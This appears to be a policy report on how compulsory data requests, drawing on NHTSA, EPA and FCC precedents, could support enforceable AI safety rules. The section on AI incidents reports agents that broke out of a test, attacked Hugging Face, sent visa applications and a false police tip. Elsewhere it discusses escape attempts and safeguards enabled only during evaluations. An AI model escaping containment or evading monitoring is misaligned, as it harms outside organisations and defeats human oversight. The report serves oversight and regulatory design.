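Recalls are harder to trace to the order, because NHTSA also uses complaints, press reports and its own inquiries. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. She doesn't say whether reports under the order prompted the recall.

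By late 2026, the order had not led to a binding standard for how automated cars must drive. The regulation to make crash reporting permanent was still only planned in July 2026, when Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reviewed the agenda. Legal 500's overview of 19 November 2026, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, doesn't mention the regulation among the agency's latest actions.

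NHTSA has been changing other rules for automated cars, mostly to remove requirements that assume a human driver. The new projects it described to Congress in March concern lights, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and gear shifts (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has begun work on driving standards but has not yet proposed any. It intends to identify the skills an automated car needs and ways to test them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman he wanted to finish before President Trump's term ends. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, the agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for these standards.

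NHTSA needs more data after five years of crash reports because it asked for reports that would help it find defects. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) calls the reporting order "an enforcement tool". Officials can learn from a crash report that a car failed to stop for a school bus. To write a standard, they also need to know how often such cars meet school buses, how reliably the best ones stop and what it would cost the others to match them. An AI regulator that wants to write a rule should ask for this kind of information from the start.

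### What counts as an AI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting.

The wording of SB 53 explains how this could happen. Apart from catastrophes, the law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into a hundred companies without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt. NHTSA's rules, by contrast, don't limit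 reporting to fatal crashes.

The October 2026 federal guidance would cover the Hugging Face breach, because an event can count as a control incident without harming anyone. According to the National Law Review, the guidance's examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders, which would cover the visa applications and the false police tip. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. But the guidance is voluntary, so developers can ignore these definitions without breaking the law.

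The federal definitions also leave developers a lot to decide. An incident requires "significant" actions, and two developers may disagree about whether an agent that reads a stranger's files without changing them has done anything significant. NHTSA avoided this problem by using events that anyone can recognise, such as an airbag going off, so that a company doesn't have to judge whether the crash was serious.

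A regulator could require an AI developer to report each time a control stops an agent from reaching a forbidden system, an agent uses a password nobody gave it, or an employee shuts an agent down for exceeding its task. But the developer could report fewer events by switching the controls off, so the regulator also has to ask which controls were running.

The form also needs to define what counts as one incident. If 200 copies of an agent attack the same company together, one developer may report one incident while another reports 200. Developers could be asked to count each affected organisation once and to report the number of agents separately.

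### Six model questions

The following questions apply these lessons. Each covers the past 12 months and asks for monthly figures where possible. An "agent" here is an AI system that takes actions on a computer, and "outside its limits" means beyond what its operator had authorised when the task began.

1. Incidents: "List every occasion on which an agent you trained or operated entered a computer system, contacted a person or spent money outside its limits, whatever its instructions were. For each, state when it happened, when and how you discovered it, which model was involved and who was affected." The answers would inform a decision on whether to ban tests that can reach live outside systems.
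2. Near-misses: "How many times did an automatic control or an employee stop an agent that was attempting such an action? State which control stopped it, and describe the ten most serious cases." If one control stops most attempts, the regulator can consider making it compulsory.
3. Agent-hours: "How many hours did agents run in training, in testing, in internal work and for customers? How many of those hours did you monitor, and in how many could the agents reach the internet?" These figures would help the regulator decide where to apply a rule first and whether to set a maximum incident rate.
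4. Evaluation results: "Give the result of every test of a model's ability to break into computer systems or evade monitoring, including unpublished tests. State the version of the model, the safeguards in use and who ran the test." This would inform a decision on whether to require outside testing before release, and what result should block a release.
5. Internal use: "Which models did your staff use before release, or without ever releasing them? State when use began and which systems each model could change without a person's approval." The regulator would use this to decide whether safety duties should begin with internal use.
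6. Automated AI research: "What share of the code changes and experiments for your newest model did an AI system carry out without a person checking them first? Give the same figure for the previous model, and explain how you measured it." This would inform a decision on whether a person must approve changes to a model's training or safeguards.

The words "whatever its instructions were" keep a developer from leaving out break-ins that it considers instructed. The regulator can sort the cases later.

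An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, so ten copies running for an hour make ten agent-hours. Suppose one developer reports 20 incidents in a million agent-hours and another reports none in 50,000. The second developer's clean record is only weak evidence that its agents are safer. If they caused incidents at the same rate as the first developer's, they would cause an average of one in 50,000 agent-hours, and there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none. Agent-hours are also a rough measure, since a faster agent does more in each hour, so the regulator may want the number of actions as well.

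The question on automated research is the hardest to answer consistently, because developers divide up work differently and a person may approve work after only glancing at it. Asking each developer for the same figure for its previous model would at least show whether that developer's figure is rising. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Without such disclosure, officials may not notice if people stop checking the work that goes into the next model.

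A regulator could require developers to answer the questions on incidents and near-misses on an ongoing basis, and the other four once a year. Before sending the questions, it should test the draft on a few engineers who don't work for the agency and clarify any question they interpret differently, since developers probably will too.

### Why a developer would answer honestly

A regulator can use the same answer to write a rule or to support a lawsuit. A developer that lists 12 break-ins helps officials write a better rule, but also gives the FTC and the victims' lawyers a list of cases.

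Suppose an incident costs a developer 10 in lawsuits and penalties if officials learn of it. If the developer reports the incident, they learn of it for certain. If it hides the incident, they find out 20% of the time, and the developer then pays the 10 plus a fine for concealment. Reporting is cheaper if

$$10 < 0.2 \times (10 + \text{fine}),$$

which means the fine has to exceed 40. If the regulator halves the liability of developers that report, a fine of more than 15 is enough. If it leaves liability alone but raises the chance of discovering a hidden incident to 40%, a fine of more than 15 is also enough. In this example, doubling the chance of discovery achieves as much as forgiving half the liability.

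On 12 November 2026, the White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose cyberattacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. These companies are mostly potential victims of AI agents. Emil Michael also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, but CNA doesn't say that developers would get the same legal protection. GovAI goes further and recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which shield those who report early and candidly.

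The obvious objection to giving developers immunity in exchange for data is that a developer could report a break-in, escape the penalty and carry on as before, while the company it harmed loses a claim. The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar exchange with livestock farms over their air emissions. A broad promise of immunity would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, since reporting one would cost less than avoiding it.

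Protecting only the report, and not the conduct it describes, would answer much of this objection. Nobody could then use the developer's own report against it in court, but a victim could still sue using its own server logs, and the regulator could still order the developer to fix the problem. The protection could exclude reckless conduct and repeats of an incident the developer had already promised to prevent. It could also lapse if the report was incomplete, so a company in Cruise's position would lose it.

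US aviation has long protected pilots who report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and pilots can confide in it more easily because it has no power to punish them. For AI, the October guidance asks developers to voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with centres at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency. Neither enforces consumer law, so a developer may speak more freely to them than to the White House task force, whose three vice chairs include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson.

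Rewards don't always persuade companies to report. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would report more about their automated cars in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because industry comments indicated that few companies would join. A carmakers' association had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants, and companies could also get exemptions in other ways. Legal protection for AI developers would face the same problem if they could stay silent without consequences, so it works best as part of a compulsory scheme.

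### Checking the answers

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require independent verification of crash reports, partly because verification would delay the reports. Instead, it compares them with police records, press coverage and consumer complaints. AI regulators have fewer such records, but GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as from the developers themselves.

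A regulator can use these outside accounts to estimate how much developers leave out. Suppose developers report 30 incidents, and victims and researchers separately report 20, of which 12 also appear on the developers' list. The developers have then reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders know about, or 60%. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is

$$\frac{30}{0.6} = 50.$$

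The two lists together contain 38 incidents, so about 12 remain unknown to the regulator. The real number of unknown incidents is probably higher, because a dramatic break-in is likely to appear on both lists and a quiet one on neither.

To get the second list, the regulator needs to make reporting easy for victims, who may not know that an AI agent attacked them. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Cloud companies can also help because they have their own records of network traffic. Employees may be the only people who know that a developer looked at an incident and decided not to report it. They need a confidential way to contact the regulator and protection from dismissal.

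Outside evaluators can compare a developer's answers with its logs. If 5% of the developer's test runs contain an unreported break-in, a random sample of 60 runs will include at least one about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% of runs contain one, evaluators need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of including it, and they will have to search most of those runs automatically. Sampling therefore works well for exposing a developer that routinely leaves things out, but it may miss a single serious case.

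None of this works if the logs no longer exist. The federal guidance recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant records of what an agent did and of the actions that controls rejected, which can be used to count near-misses. It also advises them to have people verify key facts and to cross-check with AI models from outside the family involved in the incident. An information request can make the advice on records mandatory by requiring developers to preserve specified logs from the day they receive it.

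GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face breach. They identified concrete lessons, but the limited scope of these voluntary inquiries left important questions unanswered. A regulator could choose the investigators and set the scope. It should also decide who pays them, because investigators who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

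## Turning the answers into an enforceable standard

A regulator that has complete and accurate answers still has to decide what to require. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem with mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants that burn coal or oil. In December 2009, it ordered companies to test their plants. Two years later, it finished a rule whose limits it had calculated mainly from the results.

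### From the order to the rule

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to study the health hazards of these emissions and to regulate them if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency made its first compulsory request, described in EPA's *Electric Utility Steam Generating Unit Mercury Emissions Information Collection Effort*, to help it decide. In December 2000 it concluded that regulation was justified and added power plants to the list of industries for which it must write limits. It reversed itself in 2005, but in 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the reversal because the agency had ignored the legal test for taking an industry off the list.

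Health and environmental groups sued over the missing rule, and the settlement set deadlines that a court could enforce. According to *Utility MACT Information Collection Request (ICR) Results Available for Review* (2010), a note from the environmental consultancy ALL4, the EPA had to sign a proposal by 16 March 2011 and a final rule by 16 November.

The agency now needed numbers, so it published the two notices required for paperwork clearance in July and November 2009 and sent its orders on 24 December, according to a power company's filing with the Florida Public Service Commission. The Clean Air Act let the agency order companies to run new tests as well as hand over old results. The agency could also specify the test method, and for some pollutants it made companies sample the exhaust for eight hours. An FTC 6(b) order is weaker in this respect, because the FTC can use it to require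 reports and answers but can't easily make a company run an experiment.

In July 2010 the EPA published a database of the responses so that companies and others could check it. The agency issued its proposal on 16 March 2011, the last day allowed (EPA, *Proposed Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, 2011), and received more than 900,000 comments. The final rule came about a month after the original deadline. Congress's audit office received it on 22 December 2011, and it took effect the following April (GAO, 2012). The EPA expected the rule to cut the industry's mercury emissions, then 29 tons a year, by about 90%.

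### How the best plants set the limit

Section 112(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act sets a minimum strictness for the EPA's emission limits. If an industry has 30 or more existing sources of pollution, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the agency has data. If it has fewer than 30, the EPA uses the average of the best five. This minimum is called the "floor", although it is the most a plant may emit.

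Suppose there are 50 plants. The cleanest emits 1 unit of mercury for a given amount of fuel, the next emits 2, and so on up to 50. If the agency has data for all of them, the best 12% are the cleanest six, and the floor is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6}{6} = 3.5.$$

Forty-seven plants emit more than that, including three of the six that set the floor. Emissions also vary from day to day, so a plant that averages 3 might fail a test on a bad day. The EPA therefore adds a margin. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2011), the full text of the proposal, gives the basic formula as

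$$\text{limit} = \bar{x} + t \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{3}}.$$

*x̄* is the average of the best results, *s* is their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) and *n* is the number of results. The formula includes a 3 because a compliance test averages three runs. The multiplier *t* comes from a statistical table and makes the agency 99% confident that a future test of one of the best plants will fall within the limit. With fewer results, *t* is larger.

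With one result from each of the six plants, *t* is about 3.36 and *s* about 1.87, which gives a limit just under 8. All six plants now pass, while 43 of the 50 still have to cut their emissions.

The agency can't consider cost when it calculates the floor. It then asks whether a stricter limit would be practicable and worth the money, which the D.C. Circuit (2015), the appeals court in Washington, describes as pushing "beyond current practice". The EPA took this step for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. Their mercury floor was 11 pounds per trillion British thermal units of heat from the fuel. Some of these plants already injected carbon into their exhaust to capture mercury, but only as much as their permits required. The EPA calculated that using the same equipment fully would cost between about $17,000 and $21,000 per pound of mercury removed, and proposed a limit of 4 pounds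 per trillion British thermal units.

### When the sample is skewed

The formula refers to plants "for which the Administrator has emissions information", so the choice of plants to test can change the limit. The table shows how that choice affects the floor in the invented example, before the margin. If 12% of the tested plants isn't a whole number, the agency rounds up.

| Plants that supply results | Results that set the floor | Floor |
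|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1 to 6 | 3.5 |
| Every second plant, starting with 2 | 2, 4 and 6 | 4 |
| The cleanest 25 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| All except the cleanest ten | 11 to 15 | 13 |

Testing only clean plants makes the limit stricter, because the agency averages the best 12% of an already clean group. An agency can correct for this by averaging a number of results equal to 12% of all plants in the industry. If it had tested the cleanest 25 plants but still averaged six results, it would have got the correct limit of 3.5.

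The EPA used both methods. For toxic metals and acid gases, it had aimed its tests at plants with modern controls, so it assumed it had found the best ones and averaged the results from 131 units (boilers), or 12% of all 1,091 coal-burning units. For mercury, it couldn't tell in advance which plants would do best, so it averaged the results from only 40 units, or 12% of the roughly 330 with data. Power companies objected that the mercury sample leaned towards clean plants. The appeals court rejected their challenge in April 2014, though it accepted that the agency's method might not have produced "a perfect dataset", according to a summary of *White Stallion Energy Center v. EPA* (2014) on the legal website Justia.

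The last row of the table is more worrying because the floor nearly quadruples if the owners of the ten cleanest plants withhold their results. The agency can't correct for this by counting differently, because it doesn't know which results are missing. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that owned both clean and dirty plants would have good reason to submit only the dirty plants' results. The EPA avoided this by choosing the plants itself and ordering their owners to test them.

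The agency could not fully control how the plants operated during the tests. According to the proposal, an unknown number were taking extra steps to capture mercury, such as spraying chlorine or bromine on the coal. If some did this only for the test, they made the limit stricter than normal operation would justify. An AI developer might similarly switch on extra safeguards for an official evaluation, so a regulator should ask whether those safeguards also run in normal operation.

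### The question the test results couldn't answer

The test results showed how little a power plant could emit, but not whether cutting emissions that far was worth the cost. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2012), the final rule, estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The agency could put a dollar value on only a small part of the benefit from reducing mercury, and that part came to at most $6 million a year. It estimated total benefits at $33 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from preventing deaths caused by fine particles, which the same equipment also removes.

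The EPA argued that cost was irrelevant to the first decision, whether regulating power plants was "appropriate" at all. The appeals court agreed by two votes to one, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Utility MACT (Mercury and Air Toxics Standard) Rule* reported. In his partial dissent in *White Stallion Energy Center, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Kavanaugh (2014) asked readers to imagine running the EPA and consider what they would want to know before deciding, which he said included the cost. In June 2015 the Supreme Court agreed with him about cost by five votes to four in *Michigan v. EPA*.

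The ruling came after most plants' deadline for complying, so many companies had already bought the equipment. The appeals court left the limits in force while the EPA reconsidered. The agency concluded in 2016 that regulation was appropriate even after counting the cost, withdrew that conclusion in 2020 and restored it in 2023, and the limits stayed in force throughout.

In May 2024 the EPA tightened the rule. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) lists three changes: a stricter limit on particles, compulsory continuous monitoring of them, and a stricter mercury limit for lignite plants. The agency repealed all three in February 2026, effective 27 April. EPA (2026) expects the repeal to save $670 million in compliance costs. The particle limit for existing coal plants returned from 0.010 to 0.030 pounds per million BTU, according to the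 American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Opponents have challenged the repeal in a court filing published by the environmental law group Earthjustice (2026).

The limits in force in 2026 are therefore largely the ones the EPA calculated from tests ordered in 2009. They survived a Supreme Court defeat and three changes of administration, whereas the reporting duty President Biden imposed on AI developers ended the day he left office. But the EPA nearly lost the rule over a question about cost that emissions tests couldn't settle, so regulators have good reason to ask AI developers what their safeguards cost as well as how they work.

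### Why the data became a rule

The EPA had four things that helped it turn its data into a rule, and AI safety regulators mostly lack them: a legal duty to regulate, a court-supervised deadline, a quantity it could measure, and a formula that Congress had set in advance.

Once power plants were on the list, the EPA had to regulate them whether or not its leaders wanted to. It tried to avoid this duty in 2005 and failed. No federal agency in the United States has a comparable duty to limit what AI developers do. The FTC may write rules on unfair practices but doesn't have to, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force can only make recommendations. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act already requires developers to keep their models secure, but the Commission can still decide whether to specify in more detail what that involves.

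Congress could create such a duty for AI, triggered by evidence. A statute might require the agency to issue a rule on containment if answers to a compulsory request show that agents at two or more developers have entered outside systems without permission. Lawmakers who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still support this, since no rule would follow unless the agency found the problem.

The duty alone didn't make the EPA act quickly. Eleven years passed between its decision to regulate and the final rule, and the agency took the last of the steps only after the settlement set dates. Those dates worked because the groups that sued could return to court if the agency missed them. The 120-day deadline for the Super Intelligence Force's report gives nobody that right. An AI statute would need to set a date and let outsiders sue if the government misses it.

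Finding something to measure is harder for AI agents than it was for mercury emissions. Mercury emitted per unit of heat can be compared across plants, and engineers already had methods for testing it. The closest equivalent for AI agents is incidents per agent-hour, but that figure depends on how carefully a developer looks for incidents, and it is of little use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

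The EPA had measurement problems too, and its solutions are useful for AI. It proposed limiting particles instead of setting a separate limit for every toxic metal, because equipment that catches particles should also catch the metals attached to them. In eleven tests at the EPA's own small research furnace, the equipment removed on average more than 95% of nine of the metals. Selenium was less predictable. When the furnace burned one type of coal, one kind of filter removed anywhere from none of the selenium to 73%, because much of it was a gas.

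A regulator could look for a similar stand-in for AI risk, such as the share of escape attempts that a developer's controls stop in a standard test. It would then need the equivalent of the furnace experiment to show that developers who do well on the test also have fewer real escapes. It should expect exceptions like selenium. For example, controls that stop an agent from breaking into a server might do nothing about an agent that persuades an employee to let it in.

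For dioxins and similar compounds, even eight hours of sampling didn't help much. In 1,552 of 2,334 test runs, at least one of the compounds was too scarce for the method to detect. When measuring emissions isn't practicable, the Clean Air Act lets the EPA require a way of working instead, and the EPA proposed a yearly check that each plant burns its fuel properly. This "work practice standard" is probably the best model for much of AI safety.

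The formula saved the EPA from arguing about how strict to be. It was also hard for the agency to evade. In 2007 the appeals court threw out limits for brick kilns because the agency had not based them on what the best kilns actually achieved. No AI law contains such a formula. A regulator could adopt one itself, but it should announce the formula before seeing the answers, because afterwards every developer will know which formula favours it and lobby for that one.

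### A floor for a handful of developers

Suppose a regulator did have a reliable count of incidents and only five developers to regulate, which report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 incidents per million agent-hours. Because the industry has fewer than 30 members, the floor is the average of the best five, which here includes even the worst developer. That average is 4, so only the developer reporting 10 has to improve.

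The margin for variability makes this much worse. With five results, *t* rises to about 3.75, and the formula gives

$$4 + 3.75 \times 3.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 13.7.$$

The limit is now higher than the worst developer's rate, so the rule doesn't require any developer to improve. The EPA's own figures show the same problem. For coal plants, where 131 units set the particle floor, the proposed limit was about one and a half times the average. For plants burning solid fuel made from oil, where five units set it, the limit was about five times the average.

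A single developer could also move the limit. If the one with 2 incidents reported 7, the average would rise from 4 to 5. And developers would ask for their own categories, arguing that a company that lets anyone download its models has little in common with one that runs them on its own servers. The EPA gave a separate category to plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. There were only two such units, so the floor for that category was based on their own performance.

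For new plants, the Clean Air Act sets a different minimum standard, the emissions level of the best similar source. The same rule would set the five developers' limit at 1 and require four of them to improve. Because that limit would depend entirely on one company's answer, the regulator would have to audit the answer before applying the limit to the others.

The wording for small industries would help when developers don't answer. It includes sources for which the agency "has or could reasonably obtain" information, according to the text of a 2004 decision on Justia, so the regulator couldn't leave out the most careful developer just because that developer hadn't replied.

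Basing the minimum standard on developers' practices instead of their incident counts avoids most of these problems. A rule could make any safeguard compulsory once more than half of the developers use it. In the earlier example, four of six developers cut off test agents from the outside internet, so all six would have to. An inspector can check whether a connection is open without deciding how dangerous the model is, and the regulator doesn't need statistics.

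Developers might hold back from adopting a safeguard if adoption by one more company would make it compulsory. A developer that already uses the safeguard has the opposite incentive, as S.C. Johnson did with chlorofluorocarbons. It is unclear which effect would be stronger among five or six companies that watch each other closely.

The more serious objection is that the best current practice may not be safe. If no developer can reliably contain its agents, a rule requiring everyone to match the leaders would still allow escapes. The formula for power plants has the same limitation, because it is based on what the industry has achieved rather than on what people can safely breathe. Congress dealt with this by requiring the EPA to assess the remaining risk within eight years of setting a standard, and to tighten the limits if necessary. AI developers change their methods so often that a regulator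 would need to do this every year or so.

A practice floor therefore seems feasible for routine precautions such as isolating tests, keeping logs and restricting passwords. A regulator could not use it to decide which models are too dangerous to release. If no developer has ever withheld a model on safety grounds, there is no good practice to copy, and if one has, its rivals will say that its model was different. Someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and that cannot be calculated from the companies' answers.

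### When the evidence is a trade secret

An agency that bases a rule on companies' answers generally has to let the public see the important ones. Under *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 decision of the appeals court in Washington, it can't rely on critical data that it keeps to itself. Disclosure lets people who object to a rule check the agency's reasoning, and sometimes they find mistakes. After the EPA published its power-plant proposal, companies found that the agency had converted some mercury figures incorrectly. The agency then raised the main limit for coal plants from 1.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion BTU.

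The EPA could publish those figures because the Clean Air Act lets companies protect trade secrets but excludes emissions data from that protection. The numbers that determined the limits were public by law, but companies could keep the details of their equipment private. Congress could draw the same line for AI by making incident counts, agent-hours and the results of standard tests public while keeping the technical details of a weakness confidential.

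Without such a law, developers will mark many of their answers confidential, and federal officials can face criminal charges for releasing trade secrets without authority. The agency then has to find a way to show its evidence without disclosing the confidential information.

The regulator can publish combined figures, such as an industry average, but a method that works well for a thousand boilers works badly for five developers. If the regulator announces that the five average 4 incidents per million agent-hours, the developer with 10 can work out that its rivals average 2.5. Outsiders also can't catch errors, such as an official typing that developer's 10 as a 1, which would lower the published average to 2.2.

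Another option is to release the original documents with the sensitive parts redacted. Readers can then see what the company was asked and roughly how it replied. But officials have to review every proposed redaction, and companies tend to ask for too many. The redacted passages may also be the ones that explain why an incident happened. A company that opposes the rule can delay it by contesting the redactions on each page.

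A protective order gives selected outsiders the full data if they promise not to reveal it. The US Federal Communications Commission used one when it collected data on the market for business data lines. Lawyers and economists working for the interested parties could analyse the figures on a secure system but couldn't show them to their clients. This preserves more scrutiny than the other two methods, but a small advocacy group may not be able to afford the experts. Engineers at rival developers, who would be quickest to notice a mistake, usually can't see the data. In AI it may also be hard to find qualified people who don't work for a developer or hope to work for one.

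Sometimes an agency can avoid the problem by producing its own evidence, as the EPA did with its furnace experiments, which nobody could claim as a trade secret. A government laboratory could likewise repeat a developer's tests on a released model and publish its own results, using the confidential answers only to decide what to test. This wouldn't work for past incidents, which only the developer's logs record, or for internal models that the laboratory can't use.

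The regulator should tell developers, before they answer, how it may use and disclose their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them after promising secrecy. But a company that submits its data knowing that the law allows disclosure has no such claim. An agency that promises blanket secrecy to get quick answers may therefore be unable to afford the compensation it might owe for disclosing them in a rule.

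## How often and how fast past requests led to rules

Only one of the ten compulsory requests in the table below led directly to an enforceable safety standard. The EPA issued that standard, a final rule on power plants, two years after its orders. The figures are months from the date of the order, as of early December 2026.

| Request | Order | Report or data | Proposed rule | Final rule | Outcome |
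|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions from power plants (EPA) | December 2009 | 7 | 15 | 24 | Safety rule |
| Business lines (Federal Communications Commission) | December 2012 | None | 40 | 52 | Other rule, which removed most price regulation |
| Methane from oil and gas (EPA) | November 2016 | None | 60 | 85 | Abandoned after 4 months; safety rule years later |
| Social media (FTC) | December 2020 | 45 | None | None | Report only |
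| Automated vehicles (NHTSA) | June 2021 | 12 | None | None | Enforcement; driving standard still open |
| Payment apps (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) | October 2021 | None | 25 | 37 | Other rule, since repealed |
| Advanced AI models, under the Defense Production Act (Commerce Department) | October 2023 | None | 10 | None | Abandoned after 15 months |
| AI partnerships (FTC) | January 2024 | 12 | None | None | Report only |
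| Companion chatbots (FTC) | September 2025 | None | None | None | Still open |
| AI companions (Australia's eSafety Commissioner) | October 2025 | 5 | None | None | Report only; binding codes came first |

Some of these labels are debatable. The EPA limited methane from existing wells, but under another president and long after it had withdrawn the request. For advanced AI models, the time is measured from President Biden's executive order, and the rule proposed ten months later would only have made the reporting duty permanent. Australia's parliament passed a broad online safety law 13 months after the notices, but had other reasons for doing so. The European Commission's requests of August 2026 are too recent to include.

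### How far to trust the table

Nobody keeps a full list of compulsory requests, so these are prominent cases, not a random sample. The EPA has based other emission limits on similar orders that attracted less attention, so the true success rate may be higher than one in ten. Even if the sample were random, one success in ten would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

Averages that leave out unfinished cases can understate how long rules take. Three agencies followed a request through to a final rule without abandoning it, taking 24, 37 and 52 months, an average of 38. NHTSA has gone 65 months without issuing a driving standard. If it issued one tomorrow, the average would rise to between 44 and 45 months.

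The starting date affects the measured time even more. The EPA's power plant rule took eleven years, counted from the agency's decision in 2000 to regulate the plants. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened its review of business lines in 2005, twelve years before its final order. Agencies often study a subject for years before sending a compulsory request, so the table understates how long the whole process takes.

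A rule that follows a request may also have had other causes. A request that leads to no new restriction may still have been useful if the answers showed that none was needed, as the FCC concluded about business lines.

### Business lines: the same data under two chairmen

Business lines are dedicated connections that carry calls and data for customers such as hospitals and schools. The FCC must ensure that their prices are just and reasonable. In 2012 it stopped giving phone companies new freedom to set these prices and ordered a large data collection. The FCC wanted an objective basis for reviewing and reforming its rules, according to its *Business Data Services (Formerly Special Access)*.

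The data took more than two years to arrive. FCC staff had to clarify the questions in 2013 and again in 2014, and the White House budget office approved them only in August 2014. Companies that sold or bought the lines sent their answers by early 2015.

In spring 2016 the FCC, under the Democratic chairman Tom Wheeler, proposed to regulate prices for business data services wherever competition was weak. It had not finished when Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. In April 2017, under the Republican chairman Ajit Pai, it removed most price regulation instead. The order, *Business Data Services in an Internet Protocol Environment* (2017), passed by two votes to one, with Pai in the majority. The majority found intense competition in the market after what the FCC called "a massive data collection".

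Both FCC chairmen had the same answers from companies, which showed where each company had cables but not how close a rival's cable has to be to keep prices down. In its 2017 order, the FCC counted a rival within half a mile of the customer's building as competition, on the theory that the rival could extend its network if prices rose. If the FCC had counted only rivals already connected to the building, it would have found far less competition.

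Kelley Drye's *The FCC Deregulates Most Business Data Services* notes that the FCC's order kept price rules for some slower lines in counties that failed a competition test. A federal appeals court sent part of the order back, and the FCC confirmed its conclusion in 2019. The FCC also promised to repeat the test every three years and did so in 2020 and 2023.

The FCC's 2012 data request did inform a decision, but the decision depended heavily on who led the agency. If the FCC had defined competition when it ordered the data, Ajit Pai, its later chairman, would have had to justify changing the definition.

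### Methane: a request that lasted sixteen weeks

In May 2016 the EPA limited emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from new oil and gas equipment. It also wanted to regulate equipment already in use, but needed more information about it. On 10 November, two days after Trump's election, it sent a compulsory request to more than 15,000 owners and operators. Jackson Kelly's *EPA Withdraws 2016 Information Request on Methane Emissions* (2017) describes two surveys, one covering the number and type of equipment at each site and another collecting details of methane sources and controls from a representative sample of sites.

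The EPA said it might use the answers to write a rule, according to Akin Gump's *EPA to the Oil and Gas Industry on Its Request for Information*. It gave companies 60 days to answer the first survey and 180 days to answer the second, more detailed one, so the detailed answers were due in May 2017, nearly four months after the new president took office.

Climate Central's *EPA Withdraws Request for Methane Data* reports that eleven states complained that the EPA's request to oil and gas companies amounted to "harassment", and that the agency responded within a day. Scott Pruitt, its new head, withdrew the request on 2 March 2017, so the companies no longer had to send the data. The National Law Review's *EPA Withdraws Oil and Gas Information Collection Request* describes the withdrawal as part of Trump's promise to reduce regulation. State Impact Center's *Nine AGs Objected to EPA Withdrawal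 of Information Request* (2017) records that nine state attorneys general objected, but the EPA did not send the request again.

The EPA proposed limits for existing equipment in November 2021, under President Biden, and finished them in December 2023, seven years after the original request. The limits applied to companies only through enforcement plans that states had to write first, and in 2025 the EPA extended the deadline for those plans to January 2027.

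The EPA used its Clean Air Act power to demand information for both the power-plant orders and the methane request. It sent the power-plant orders eleven months into a president's first term, when a settlement that would commit it to a deadline for a rule was on the way. It sent the methane request ten weeks before a president left office and had no deadline for a rule, so Pruitt could stop the work with a short announcement.

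### Payment apps: a rule that Congress cancelled

In October 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces US consumer finance law, ordered six technology companies, including Apple, Google and PayPal, to explain their payment services. The bureau asked what data they collected about purchases, how they used it and whether they shut out rivals. Because the orders went to only six companies, the bureau could avoid clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

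The bureau proposed a rule in November 2023 and finished it a year later. The rule allowed its examiners to inspect any nonbank company that handled at least 50 million consumer payments a year. The bureau expected this to cover about seven companies. Its proposal had set the threshold at 5 million payments, which would have covered about 17.

The rule gave the bureau a way to check whether companies obeyed existing law and, in practice, another source of information. It did not restrict what companies could do with payment data, a main subject of the orders. The table therefore lists it as "other rule".

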